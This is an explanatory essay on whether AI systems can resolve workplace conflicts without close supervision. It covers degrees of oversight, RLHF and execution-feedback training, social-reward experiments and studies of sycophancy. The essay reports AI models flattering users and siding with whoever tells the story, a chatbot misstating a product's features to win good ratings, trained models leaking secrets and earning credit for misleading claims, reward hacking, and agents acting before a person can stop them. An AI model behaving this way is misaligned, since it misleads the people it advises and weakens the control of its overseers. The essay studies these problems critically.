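# Can AI systems solve problems between people, such as organisational dynamics, without close human supervision?

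## What makes a problem between people different, and what supervision means

A human-to-human problem lies in the relations between people, so a solution works only if the people concerned accept it and act on it. Examples include quarrels between colleagues, disputed decisions, hiring, managing staff and friction between departments. People already ask AI systems for advice on such problems, and some companies let the systems act on them. Whether that can work without a person checking each step depends partly on how these problems differ from others and partly on what checking involves in practice.

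In an ordinary case, two team leads miss a deadline and blame each other. The design lead says engineering kept changing the requirements, and the engineering lead says the designs came late. Their manager has heard both versions more than once, and she asks an AI to sort it out.

### Five features of the quarrel

The two leads do not agree on what the problem is. One thinks it is about planning, the other about punctuality, and either may privately think it is about respect. *Dimensions of Conflict Frame* (Pinkley, 1992) describes three dimensions along which disputants see a conflict: relationship or task, emotional or intellectual, and compromise or winning. Disputants with a relationship frame cared more about procedure, while those with a task frame cared about who gets what, so dividing the blame might satisfy one lead and miss the other's complaint. *Conflict Frames of Reference* (Pinkley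 and Northcraft, 1994) found that frames significantly influence both how a negotiation runs and how it ends. In Pinkley's results, the two sides typically shared a frame on relationship versus task and on compromise versus winning, but differed more often on whether the matter was emotional or intellectual. The two leads may therefore agree that they are arguing about work, even if one is furious and the other sees only a logistics problem.

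Each lead also has private information. Suppose the design lead lent the team's best designer to another project for two weeks, and the engineering lead knows that a senior programmer is about to resign. Neither lead is likely to mention this in an account written for the manager, so an AI working from the two accounts would miss the two main causes of the problem, however carefully it reasoned.

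The two teams' interests only partly conflict. Both want the next release to go out on time, but each would prefer the other to be blamed in the annual review. So whatever they tell the manager (or the AI) is meant to help their own case as well as to report what happened.

The people involved also have to accept the AI's finding, because even a correct finding does not solve the problem if one of them quietly resists it. The AI might correctly conclude that the changed requirements caused most of the delay. If the engineering lead thinks this is unfair, he can agree to it in the meeting and then answer the design team's messages a day late.

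Finally, people find out late, if ever, whether the advice worked. The next deadline is three months away. If the teams meet it, the advice may have helped, or the project may have been easier. If the leads stop complaining, they may have made peace or given up on each other. Nobody can repeat the quarter with different advice and compare the results.

In a scheduling clash, two leads with busy calendars need an hour together this week. A program can list the free slots, and anyone can check the answer by opening the calendars. *Conceptualizing the Construct of Interpersonal Conflict*, a paper on conflict in organisations, defines interpersonal conflict as a process between people who depend on one another and who react with negative emotion to perceived disagreement and to interference with their goals. A scheduling clash involves dependence and interference, but usually not disagreement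 or negative emotion. It can turn into a quarrel if one lead decides that the other always gets the good slots. The difference also matters for training, because developers can score code by running it (reinforcement learning from execution feedback, RLEF), but they rely on people's ratings for advice about a quarrel (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF).

Part of this list goes back to *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), in which the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber described "wicked" problems. "Wicked" here means resistant to solution rather than evil, and the philosopher C. West Churchman had used the term in print in 1967. Rittel and Webber argued that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because any statement of the problem already favours one kind of remedy. It has no stopping rule, so work on it ends when time or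 patience runs out. Its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and the parties judge them according to their own interests. No test settles whether a solution worked, because its effects keep spreading, and every attempt counts because it changes the situation for the next one.

Disagreement over what the problem is, late or missing evidence of success, and conflicting interests all appear in Rittel and Webber's account. Private information and the need for acceptance are more familiar from negotiation. Rittel and Webber were writing about public policy problems such as poverty and crime, which are far larger than a dispute between two team leads, and many office disputes are resolved quickly. Their account applies to these disputes in a narrower sense, because the manager cannot look up the right answer afterwards and the AI cannot try five solutions on the same two people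 and keep the best.

### Organisational dynamics, language models and agents

Organisational dynamics also shape the quarrel. These are the patterns of influence, trust, conflict, habit and informal rules by which people in an organisation affect one another. For example, the engineering lead may have lunch with the director every week, or the design team may have padded its estimates ever since a reprimand two years ago, and engineering may have learned to ignore them. None of this is written down, yet it may explain the missed deadline better than either side's account, and a remedy that doesn't address it will probably fail.

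The AI in the example is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on LLMs. An agent is a language model with tools, such as email, a payment card or a calendar, that it can use over many steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) distinguishes a chatbot, which returns a single output for each query, from an agent, which carries out a series of actions without a person programming or directing each one. A chatbot could give the manager three paragraphs on the missed deadline, while an agent could read the project's message history, write to both leads, call a meeting and move the date on which designs are due. An AI already manages the staff of one shop in San Francisco.

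*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a choice separate from the agent's capability. By this definition, a very capable agent that must ask before every action has less autonomy than a crude one that runs all night unattended.

### Four degrees of supervision

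Engineers have used scales for decades to describe how work is divided between people and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues use five levels named after the user's role, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who has only an emergency off-switch. Four levels are enough for problems between people.

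*Advice.* The AI advises and a person acts, so the AI sends nothing to anyone else. The manager asks the AI what caused the missed deadline, reads the answer, and decides whether to talk to the two leads and what to tell them.

Under *approval*, the AI proposes each step and a person approves it. An agent drafts a message to both leads, then a meeting agenda, then a new rule for handing over designs, and each time it waits for the manager to agree before anything reaches the leads.

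In *watching*, the AI acts while a person observes. The agent writes to the leads, discusses the handover date with them and changes it, while the manager follows along and can stop it. She can change the date back, but she can't undo the engineering lead having read the message that held him responsible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says of agents in general that asking a person about an irreversible action after the agent has taken it only notifies them and no longer gives them control.

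Under *review on complaint*, a person looks at what the AI did only if someone objects, so detecting a mistake falls to the person it hurt. Here the agent handles disputes across the company and the manager does not follow them. If the engineering lead thinks the ruling is wrong, he has to know that he can object and be willing to do so, and by then the new rule has been in force for weeks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a slightly tighter arrangement, in which people set objectives and review overall performance, and notes that even then they notice harm to individuals late.

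Advice and approval are close supervision because a person approves each consequential step before it takes effect. Watching and review on complaint are loose supervision because the AI acts by itself while a person watches or can be called in.

Approval and watching differ more sharply than a sliding scale suggests. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) describe a required approval as a gate, which blocks an action until a person contributes, and a power to intervene as a switch, which lets the action go ahead unless she stops it. They point out that the older automation scales treat this difference as just another step. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six, it proceeds unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Suppose the agent has drafted a stern message to the design lead and the manager is in a meeting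 with her phone off. If the agent has to ask before sending, it waits for her answer, but if it sends the message after ten minutes unless she objects, the message goes out before she leaves the meeting.

A gate, however, does not guarantee that the person approving a decision has thought about it. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham police in England introduced in 2017 to rate how likely suspects were to reoffend. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. Formally, the tool only gave advice, which is the tightest of the four degrees of supervision. The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume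 that the system decides by itself and supervise it accordingly. The same could happen with the manager if she gets into the habit of pasting the AI's text into an email and sending it.

People also loosen supervision as they get used to a system. New users of Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's programming agent, let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent, according to a summary of Anthropic's research published by CFA UK, a British body for investment professionals. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still paying attention but had moved from approving its actions to watching them. A bad change to a file is usually easy to reverse in programming, and the figures do not show whether managers would behave the same way with messages to their staff.

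Some loosening of supervision may be unavoidable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them. It proposes that people make decisions at set points, which developers and users should choose according to how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. Agents that have proved reliable would have looser rules. In the case of the two leads, the agent might be allowed to find a meeting time alone but need approval for anything that assigns blame. The proposal requires evidence that an agent is reliable, which takes a long time to gather when the agent is handling quarrels.

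### Able, noticed, entitled

Arguments about whether AI should handle problems between people often mix three questions: whether the AI can do it, whether anyone would notice its errors, and whether it is legitimate for an AI to decide. People disagree about all three, and answering one does not settle the others.

In *Can AI ever be ‘just another teammate’?*, Toegel (2025), who teaches organisational behaviour at the business school IMD, expects AI to miss the unspoken social dynamics that people pick up naturally. Toegel also thinks that with training it could recognise growing tension in a team and help to resolve it. Phil Floyd, who heads investigations at the firm CMP, reports that employees already use AI to script feedback and rehearse awkward conversations, but argues that healthy relationships at work still depend on human listening, curiosity and empathy. Both are informed opinions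 rather than measurements. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, raise the possibility that human intervention could make results worse when the information is too complex for the person to follow. That seems more plausible for a large data analysis than for the missed deadline, where the facts nobody has told the AI are a bigger problem than the complexity of what it has read.

Whether an AI's error gets noticed depends on the people supervising it as well as on the software. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at it: users who face repeated requests for approval stop reading them closely, they tend to accept a machine's suggestions even when these are wrong, and with long use they lose the skill they would need to step in. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence on agents comes from programming. A cleaner test comes from a 2023 medical study, described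 by the EDPS, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggested ratings beside them. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. Errors may be even harder to notice in a workplace dispute, where a manager has two conflicting stories rather than an image with a right answer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) takes a more hopeful view, treating oversight as a process that organisations can design, in which people monitor a system, assess the risks and decide whether to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues also propose remedies, including deliberate pauses in the agent's work and rotating overseers, so the disagreement is largely about how much of the damage good design can undo.

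Even if an AI were capable and its mistakes were easy to see, there would still be the question of whether it is entitled to decide. Toegel separates "Can we use AI to do this task?" from "Should we?", and asks whether an AI should have a vote when a team is split. One view is that the quality of the decision is what matters, and that a consistent machine may treat the two leads more fairly than a manager who likes one of them better. Another is that people are owed a decision by someone who can answer for it and has to live with the result. People also disagree about how much authority should come with competence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions, reports that Morris and colleagues suggested in 2023 that AI systems will reach higher levels of autonomy as their general capabilities grow, whereas Feng and colleagues want developers to set autonomy deliberately, whatever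 the system can do. Workplaces routinely separate authority from competence in this way. An outside consultant might understand the quarrel better than anyone who works there and still have no power to move the engineering lead to another team.

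## How RLHF and RLEF train a model, and why quarrels give a weaker signal than code

A language model is first trained on a vast amount of text. At this stage, it only continues whatever text it receives. Given the manager's account of the missed deadline, it might add a third lead with a grievance of his own, because stories often continue that way. Developers therefore train the model further to answer her, using a score that separates good answers from bad ones. RLHF takes this score from people's ratings, and RLEF takes it from running the code the model writes.

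### Training on people's comparisons

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual RLHF pipeline in three stages. Developers first train the language model to imitate sample answers. They then build a reward model, and finally train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model comes from comparisons. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, a person marks the better one, and the developers repeat this thousands of times. People find it hard to give an answer 6.5 out of 10 and mean the same thing by it a week later, but they can usually say which of two answers they prefer. To turn these choices into scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

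P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B). If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if A's reward is higher by 2, it is 88 per cent. Developers adjust the reward model until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices the raters made. After that, the reward model can score answers that nobody has read.

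The last stage of training maximises this quantity:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved from the starting model. To calculate it, developers divide the probability of each answer the new model produces by that answer's probability under the starting model, take the logarithm, and average the results. The number β (beta) sets how strongly training penalises this movement. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only a fitted estimate of what people like, and without the penalty a language model tends to end up giving odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

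An example with invented numbers shows how this can affect a quarrel. Raters read only the engineering lead's account of the missed deadline, followed by two replies. One reply takes his side, and the other asks what the design lead would say. If 70 per cent of the raters prefer the reply that takes his side, the preference formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. In the best possible new model, each reply's probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model gave the two replies equally often and β is 0.5, the odds of siding with him rise from even to e^(0.85/0.5), or about 5.4 to 1. The new model therefore gives the reply that takes his side about 84 per cent of the time.

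With the reward of the even-handed reply set at zero, the objective works out as follows:

| Share of replies that take his side | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| 84% | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The raters split 70 to 30, but the trained model takes his side 84 per cent of the time. With β at 1 it would have matched the raters' split, and with β at 0.25 it would take his side 97 per cent of the time. The raters did nothing wrong, since they judged the account they were given. If they had read the design lead's account instead, they might well have preferred the reply that took the design lead's side. A reward model fitted to both sets of choices would give higher scores to replies that side with whoever is telling the story. This is one way training can produce sycophancy, which does measurable harm in advice about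 personal conflicts.

### Training on the results of running code

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues at Meta, 2024) replaced the rater with a set of tests. A language model wrote a solution to a programming competition problem, and the system ran the code on a few public tests, each with an input and an expected output. If a test failed, the model received the result as text, such as an error message, and tried again. Once the public tests passed, or after three attempts, the system ran further tests that the model had never seen. The reward was 1 if the program passed every test and −1 if it failed any, with 0.2 subtracted for each response without valid code. As in RLHF, there was also a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) also calls this method RLEF.

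The hidden tests are needed because a model that has seen the public tests' expected outputs in its feedback could copy them into its next attempt and pass those tests without solving the problem.

The researchers tested the effect of the training using CodeContests, a benchmark of competition programming problems. With up to three attempts at each of the 165 test problems, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 solved 27.5 per cent before the training and 40.1 per cent after it. The 8-billion-parameter version improved from 10.5 to 16.0 per cent. These models are now old, so the scores are useful mainly as a comparison of before and after.

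The training also changed how the models used feedback. Before training, the larger model solved 26.2 per cent of the problems with three independent attempts, and only slightly more when it could read the test results between attempts. After training, reading the results raised the share it solved by almost ten percentage points. When Gehring and colleagues replaced the results with those of an unrelated program, the trained models became much worse at repairing their errors, which suggests that they had been using the content of the feedback and not just benefiting from another try.

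By 2026 researchers had used training on checkable results well beyond programming contests. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) cite such work in mathematics and programming, where they say clear and verifiable rewards are often available. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to everyday coordination, such as splitting a bill. These research papers do not show how much of a commercial chatbot's training relies on checkable results.

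### What would replace the tests in a quarrel

The tests exist before the model writes its code, and their results don't depend on how confidently the model explains it. Developers can run them on as many new attempts as they like. A program can still pass every test and fail on an input nobody thought of, and a badly written test can reject a correct program. But developers can read the tests, find the fault and fix it.

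Developers who wanted a similar score for advice to the two team leads would have several poor options. They could ask the leads whether the advice was fair, but the AI could raise the engineering lead's rating by flattering him. They could ask the manager, but the manager has the same two conflicting stories as the AI. Counting complaints would reward advice that discourages people from complaining. Waiting for the next deadline would give them only one ambiguous result.

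This is the argument from missing ground truth. Training moves a model towards whatever raises its score. With code, the score depends on what the program does when it runs. With a quarrel, the scores that arrive quickly are people's opinions, which the model's answer can sway. Scores that don't depend on opinion arrive late and are also affected by other causes. Training a model on quarrels is therefore more likely to raise its score than to make its help better.

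The argument has limits, partly because raters can give a consistent signal about conversation. When four annotators scored the individual remarks in 20 dialogues for Yu and colleagues, each pair's scores correlated at between 0.72 and 0.93. But outsiders who agree about a transcript may still be wrong about what the people in the dispute would accept. A model can also learn a good deal about quarrels before RLHF starts, from the novels, advice columns and case reports in its training text. The missing ground truth makes errors harder to find and correct, but it doesn't show that the model's advice is bad.

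Researchers have little other evidence on outcomes. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days, says the effects of such use on people's relationships with one another are largely unexamined.

### Scoring single remarks: Sotopia-RL

Yu and colleagues tried to get a finer training signal from conversations in SOTOPIA, a simulated environment where two language models play characters with private goals and another model scores the result. In an example from the rating guide, Donovan wants to persuade his friend Noah to watch a comedy. He argues for it, offers to buy Noah a bubble tea, and gets 9 out of 10 for reaching his goal.

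A mark for the whole conversation does not show which remarks earned it. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o read each finished conversation and give every remark a share of the credit, between 0 and 1. They multiplied that share by the conversation's mark to get the remark's score. They also scored each remark this way for maintaining the relationship and for gaining knowledge, put the three scores on a common scale, and averaged them. Then they trained a reward model to predict the averages and used it to train a small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

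The model scored much higher when GPT-4o knew how the conversation ended before assigning credit to each remark. On 14 hard scenarios, the model trained this way scored 7.81 out of 10 for reaching its goal. When GPT-4o had seen only what came before each remark, the trained model scored 6.69, slightly below a model that only imitated GPT-4o's conversations. The imitating model was the conversation partner in all these tests. With GPT-4o as the partner, the trained model scored 7.17, and GPT-4o playing the same role scored 6.97.

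Human raters saw less improvement than GPT-4o did. Four annotators, who did not know which method had produced which speaker, gave the trained model 5.89, while GPT-4o gave it 7.81. The model beat an earlier method, Sotopia-π, by 0.97 points in GPT-4o's scores and 0.48 in the annotators'. It beat a version that rewarded only the goal by 0.60 points in GPT-4o's scores and 0.09 in the annotators'. Yu and colleagues argue that their results are not reward hacking, meaning a higher score without a real improvement, because the gain held up with five different partner models and five different model judges. The annotators also ranked the methods in the same order as GPT-4o. But they read only 28 conversations per method, and most of the benefit of rewarding more than the goal appears only in language models' scores.

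The trained model also became worse at keeping secrets. On a scale from −10 to 0, it scored −0.61 for secrecy across all 90 scenarios, compared with −0.09 for the model that only imitated. The drop is small, but it would matter if the engineering lead had told the AI in confidence that his senior programmer was about to resign.

Each reward in this scheme is tied to one character's private goal, which makes it poorly suited to settling a dispute. Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better outcome, and a claim that helps can earn credit. They used only synthetic dialogues for training and left tests with people for future work. They also warn that current testing may miss manipulative or deceptive behaviour. Two later projects, *One Model, All Roles* (2026) and *SAVOIR* (2026), change how a model learns from such conversations but still work only within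 SOTOPIA, so they don't narrow the gap between simulated and real people.

### Judging after the consequences: RLHS

Liang and colleagues argue that RLHF is weak because people rate advice before they see its results. The rater has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the advice itself can influence the guess. In their example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot falsely tells him that a particular television has it, and he rates the conversation highly because he has not yet switched the television on.

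Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), delays the rating. A simulated customer questions the chatbot, decides whether to buy, and learns whether the product meets the requirement. A simulated rater then chooses the better of two conversations. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, acted as the rater and generated the outcomes. For comparison, the researchers trained other models on ratings given straight after the conversation. They also repeated the experiment with restaurant recommendations and course advice.

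They measured the benefit to the customer directly. A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, and making no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1. In the shopping task, training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction, but this measure fell below zero. Training on ratings made in hindsight raised both.

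Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, one trained with RLHF and the other with RLHS. Right after the conversation, participants rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for RLHF and 3.69 for RLHS. Once they learned whether their choice met the requirement, the RLHF rating fell to 2.65 and the RLHS rating barely changed, at 3.71. The benefit measure averaged −0.16 with RLHF and 0.43 with RLHS, and participants regretted 64 per cent of their decisions with RLHF and 23 per cent with RLHS.

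These shoppers were real, but the raters whose choices trained the models were simulated, so the comparison uses a simulation of RLHF. The researchers also assigned the shoppers' requirements and generated in advance the answers they read. Within those limits, the result is strong and directly relevant to the argument from missing ground truth, because people gave a chatbot that misled them almost the same immediate ratings as one that served them well.

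This method is harder to apply to a quarrel. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes need not be accurate, because the simulator works independently of what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the facts. A television's resolution stays the same whatever anyone says about it, but the engineering lead's behaviour next week depends partly on how the AI words its finding. A simulator would have to account for that wording, and training could then favour wording that exploits the simulator's mistakes about people. The simulator would also have to predict the lead's reaction without knowing about the programmer who is leaving. Liang and colleagues concede that complex processes with many stages may need more adaptive simulation.

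### Outcomes in place of ratings in 2026

HICO-Bench, a benchmark by Kang and colleagues, comes close to a test suite for dealings between people. It contains 180 everyday scenarios in which two language models have to agree on a plan. For example, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with tomorrow's client pitch. In one version she can attend and wants him to review a slide, and in the other she can't and needs him to present. Only the model playing Maya is told which version applies, so if Leo makes the same offer in both, he fails at least one. Afterwards each model separately records the plan. A program checks that the two records match and satisfy both sides' private conditions, and a language model checks that the conversation supports the plan.

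Across the thirteen models in the benchmark, 36 per cent of the conversations that a model judge had rated at least 8 out of 10 for reaching the goal failed the checks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher average rating than Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 against 9.54) but passed only 52 per cent of the tasks, compared with 82.5 per cent for Gemini. Because the ratings come from the SOTOPIA scheme, these results make Sotopia-RL's high marks look less reliable.

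Kang and colleagues also trained a small model on the checked results. After each turn, they asked the model what plan it would record if the conversation ended there, and they rewarded the turns after which its plans fitted the two versions of the scenario. Success rose from 49 to 68 of the 240 test tasks (20.4 to 28.3 per cent). Two standard training methods that used the same final reward reached 25.0 and 26.3 per cent, so most of the gain came from having a checkable outcome. The model improved most on tasks about agreeing on a quantity and did not improve on tasks about dividing a cost or a resource.

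Language models played both sides throughout, and a program could check the plan because the researchers had fixed every private condition in advance. Nobody has written down what the two team leads want, and either may want something they would not admit to. The method suits the part of their dispute that resembles a scheduling clash, such as agreeing on a handover date that both teams can keep, but it doesn't address the part about blame.

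When training uses outcomes from real people, they tend to be ones that a computer already records. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, on predictions of how real users would behave, including whether they would return within a few days. They could not measure changes in symptoms at this scale because questionnaires burden users and many people drop out, whereas the system logs return visits automatically.

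Before release, Zhu and colleagues tested different rewards on simulated users. Rewarding only users' agreement with the chatbot produced more than nine-tenths of the rise in predicted return visits that a mixture of 26 signals produced. When the training favoured agreement and similar signals, the simulated users wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop in distress to people disclosing less rather than feeling better. They chose the mixture to avoid this, and report that in a live test more users returned and signs of therapeutic progress improved. However, the developer was studying its own product. Return visits also reflect how users get on with the chatbot, and someone who comes back every evening to complain about a colleague may not have spoken to the colleague at all.

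Sales offer a more definite outcome. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a sales agent that the author's own company trained to prefer remarks that had come before progress towards a purchase. A remark can precede a purchase without causing it, so the agent's trial on 20 websites with staffed chat matters more than its training data. In that trial, 11.26 per cent of the visitors who engaged with the agent bought something or took a similar step, against 11.20 per cent of those who engaged with human staff. A single-author paper from the vendor is weak evidence, and a sale is a much simpler result than a settled dispute. Neither Tannenbaum nor Zhu and colleagues trained a model on whether two people resolved a conflict with each other.

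### Supervision in training and supervision in use

RLHF takes a lot of human supervision, but the raters finish their work before the manager opens the program. They compared answers to other people's prompts and know nothing about her two team leads. In the invented example, their choices set how often the model takes the speaker's side, but no rater judges whether it should do so in today's message. A manager who approves messages before they go out sees the actual text, and she may know that the engineering lead has a point this time, or that the design lead has just come back from sick leave.

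Approval has the opposite weakness because it doesn't change the model by itself. If the manager rewrites a harsh message, the leads receive a better one, but she may have to make the same change next month unless the developer collects her correction and trains the model on it. Neither kind of supervision can replace the other, and an agent that thousands of raters helped to train can still be acting under loose supervision, or none.

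In programming, some of the checks used in training are still available when the model is in use. The models that Gehring and colleagues trained still received test results while they worked on new problems, and their ability to repair errors depended on those results. An agent that writes to the two leads also gets replies, but a polite answer from the engineering lead does not show that he accepts the finding, and the agent has no hidden tests to check whether he does.

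## Advice to one side of a quarrel

Suppose the engineering lead, instead of waiting for his manager, describes the missed deadline to a chatbot and asks whether he was wrong to blame the design team. The chatbot only advises, so he has to notice when the advice is bad, but experiments from 2026 suggest that people are poor judges of advice that takes their side.

### How often models take the user's side

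The main evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 forum posts about personal conflicts, and 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as faking a former supervisor's signature. A language model then identified the answers that explicitly affirmed the user's action and those that explicitly did not, and the researchers checked its judgements against those of human raters. They measured the share of affirming answers among all those that took a clear position.

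On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a dispute and ask other users whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues used only posts where users had voted that the poster was in the wrong, so the human rate of affirmation was zero by design. The models affirmed the poster in 51 per cent of these cases on average. In one example, which the technology news site The Decoder reprinted, someone had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

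The models also affirmed 47 per cent of the harmful actions. On the ordinary requests for advice, people affirmed the action in 39 per cent of cases, and the paper reports that the models' average was 48 per cent higher. Its headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The 49 per cent appears to be a gap in percentage points, because the charts show each model's distance from the human rate, and a ratio would be undefined for the forum, where the human rate was zero.

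The measure leaves out answers that took no clear position. For the ordinary requests, the median model took a clear position in only 885 of 3,027 answers, less than a third. The 48-point gap therefore describes only what models do when they take a clear position.

### Three experiments with the people who get the advice

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They preregistered all three, recording their analysis plans in advance.

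In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from the forum. In each case, forum users had judged against the person who posted, while GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants read an AI reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the forum. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour. People who read the endorsing reply felt 62 per cent more in the right and were 28 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like made no significant difference to either result.

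In the second experiment, the researchers gave 801 people the neutral replies, telling some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and rated its reply lower, but the reply influenced them just as much. Endorsement raised participants' sense of being in the right by 43 per cent and cut their willingness to repair by 21 per cent. The effects were stronger among those who thought the adviser was objective.

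In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed the user's actions about as often as leading commercial systems did, and the other did not endorse them. Compared with the other version, the endorsing one made people feel 25 per cent more in the right and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship.

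The table gives the estimated effect of the endorsing reply in each experiment, in points on a seven-point scale. Moral trust here means belief in the adviser's integrity.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair | Moral trust in the adviser | Wish to use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.61 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, source varied | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.68 | +0.96 |
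| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.45 | +0.61 |

The effects on judgement were much smaller when the conflict was real. People already have memories and opinions about their own quarrels, which eight rounds of chat may not shift much. A half-point change in willingness to apologise is still noticeable after one short conversation.

These figures compare endorsement with disapproval. The experiments had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, participants often took neutral replies as agreement. The results therefore don't show how people would have felt if they had asked nobody, and the disapproving chatbot may account for some of the difference by making people more apologetic. In the live experiment, nobody established who had been at fault. Being less willing to apologise is a loss if the person owed an apology, but some participants may not have owed one.

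### Why users' ratings hide the problem

Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and often called the endorsing chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". A developer with only these ratings would conclude that the better product was the version that made people less willing to repair the relationship.

Through RLHF, ratings like these can make the next model more agreeable. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined human preference datasets that developers use for training and found that they reward sycophantic answers. Unlike the shoppers in the RLHS experiment, the engineering lead may never learn anything that would make him lower his rating.

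Cheng and colleagues also argue that developers have little reason to fix sycophancy, because agreement brings users back, and they want regulators to consider requiring tests for it before release. Their experiments support the claim about users, but the researchers did not study how companies decide. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the public complained that it was sycophantic. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites the episode as an example of a fault that can go unnoticed until a model is in use. The episode also shows that flattery can become obvious enough to harm a company. The replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more moderate, and their readers liked them.

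### Objections, and what newer models do

The chatbots had only one side of the story, but that can't explain the 51 per cent, because the forum's readers also had only the author's account and still found fault with it. A one-sided account probably matters more in ordinary quarrels, where it may leave out something as important as the senior programmer's planned resignation. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), an interview study with young adults in the US, one participant said that people give the AI only "a small snapshot of what's going on with them".

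The experiments also measured intentions, which people do not always carry out. The letters that participants wrote to the other person come a little closer to behaviour. Among people who had the disapproving reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50 per cent of those who had the endorsing one. But apologising in a letter written for researchers is much easier than apologising to a colleague in person. This analysis was also exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the main results.

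In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter that *Science* published in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the experiments establish a causal effect but questioned the human standard. Meng objected that popular online comments and expert answers may not resemble real social life, where people flatter one another too (quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Simanaitis, 2026). Meng also warned that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and attract fewer users.

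Cheng and colleagues conceded in their reply that no single human standard is right, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict because users often expect that kind of opinion from an AI, and paid online raters gave similar results. They wrote that it remains open whether close friends would affirm people more or less often. The reply only partly answers Meng's objection. If the engineering lead would otherwise have complained to a friend on his own team, the chatbot's advice may be no worse than the friend's. It could still mislead him more if he takes it for a neutral opinion, since participants who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected.

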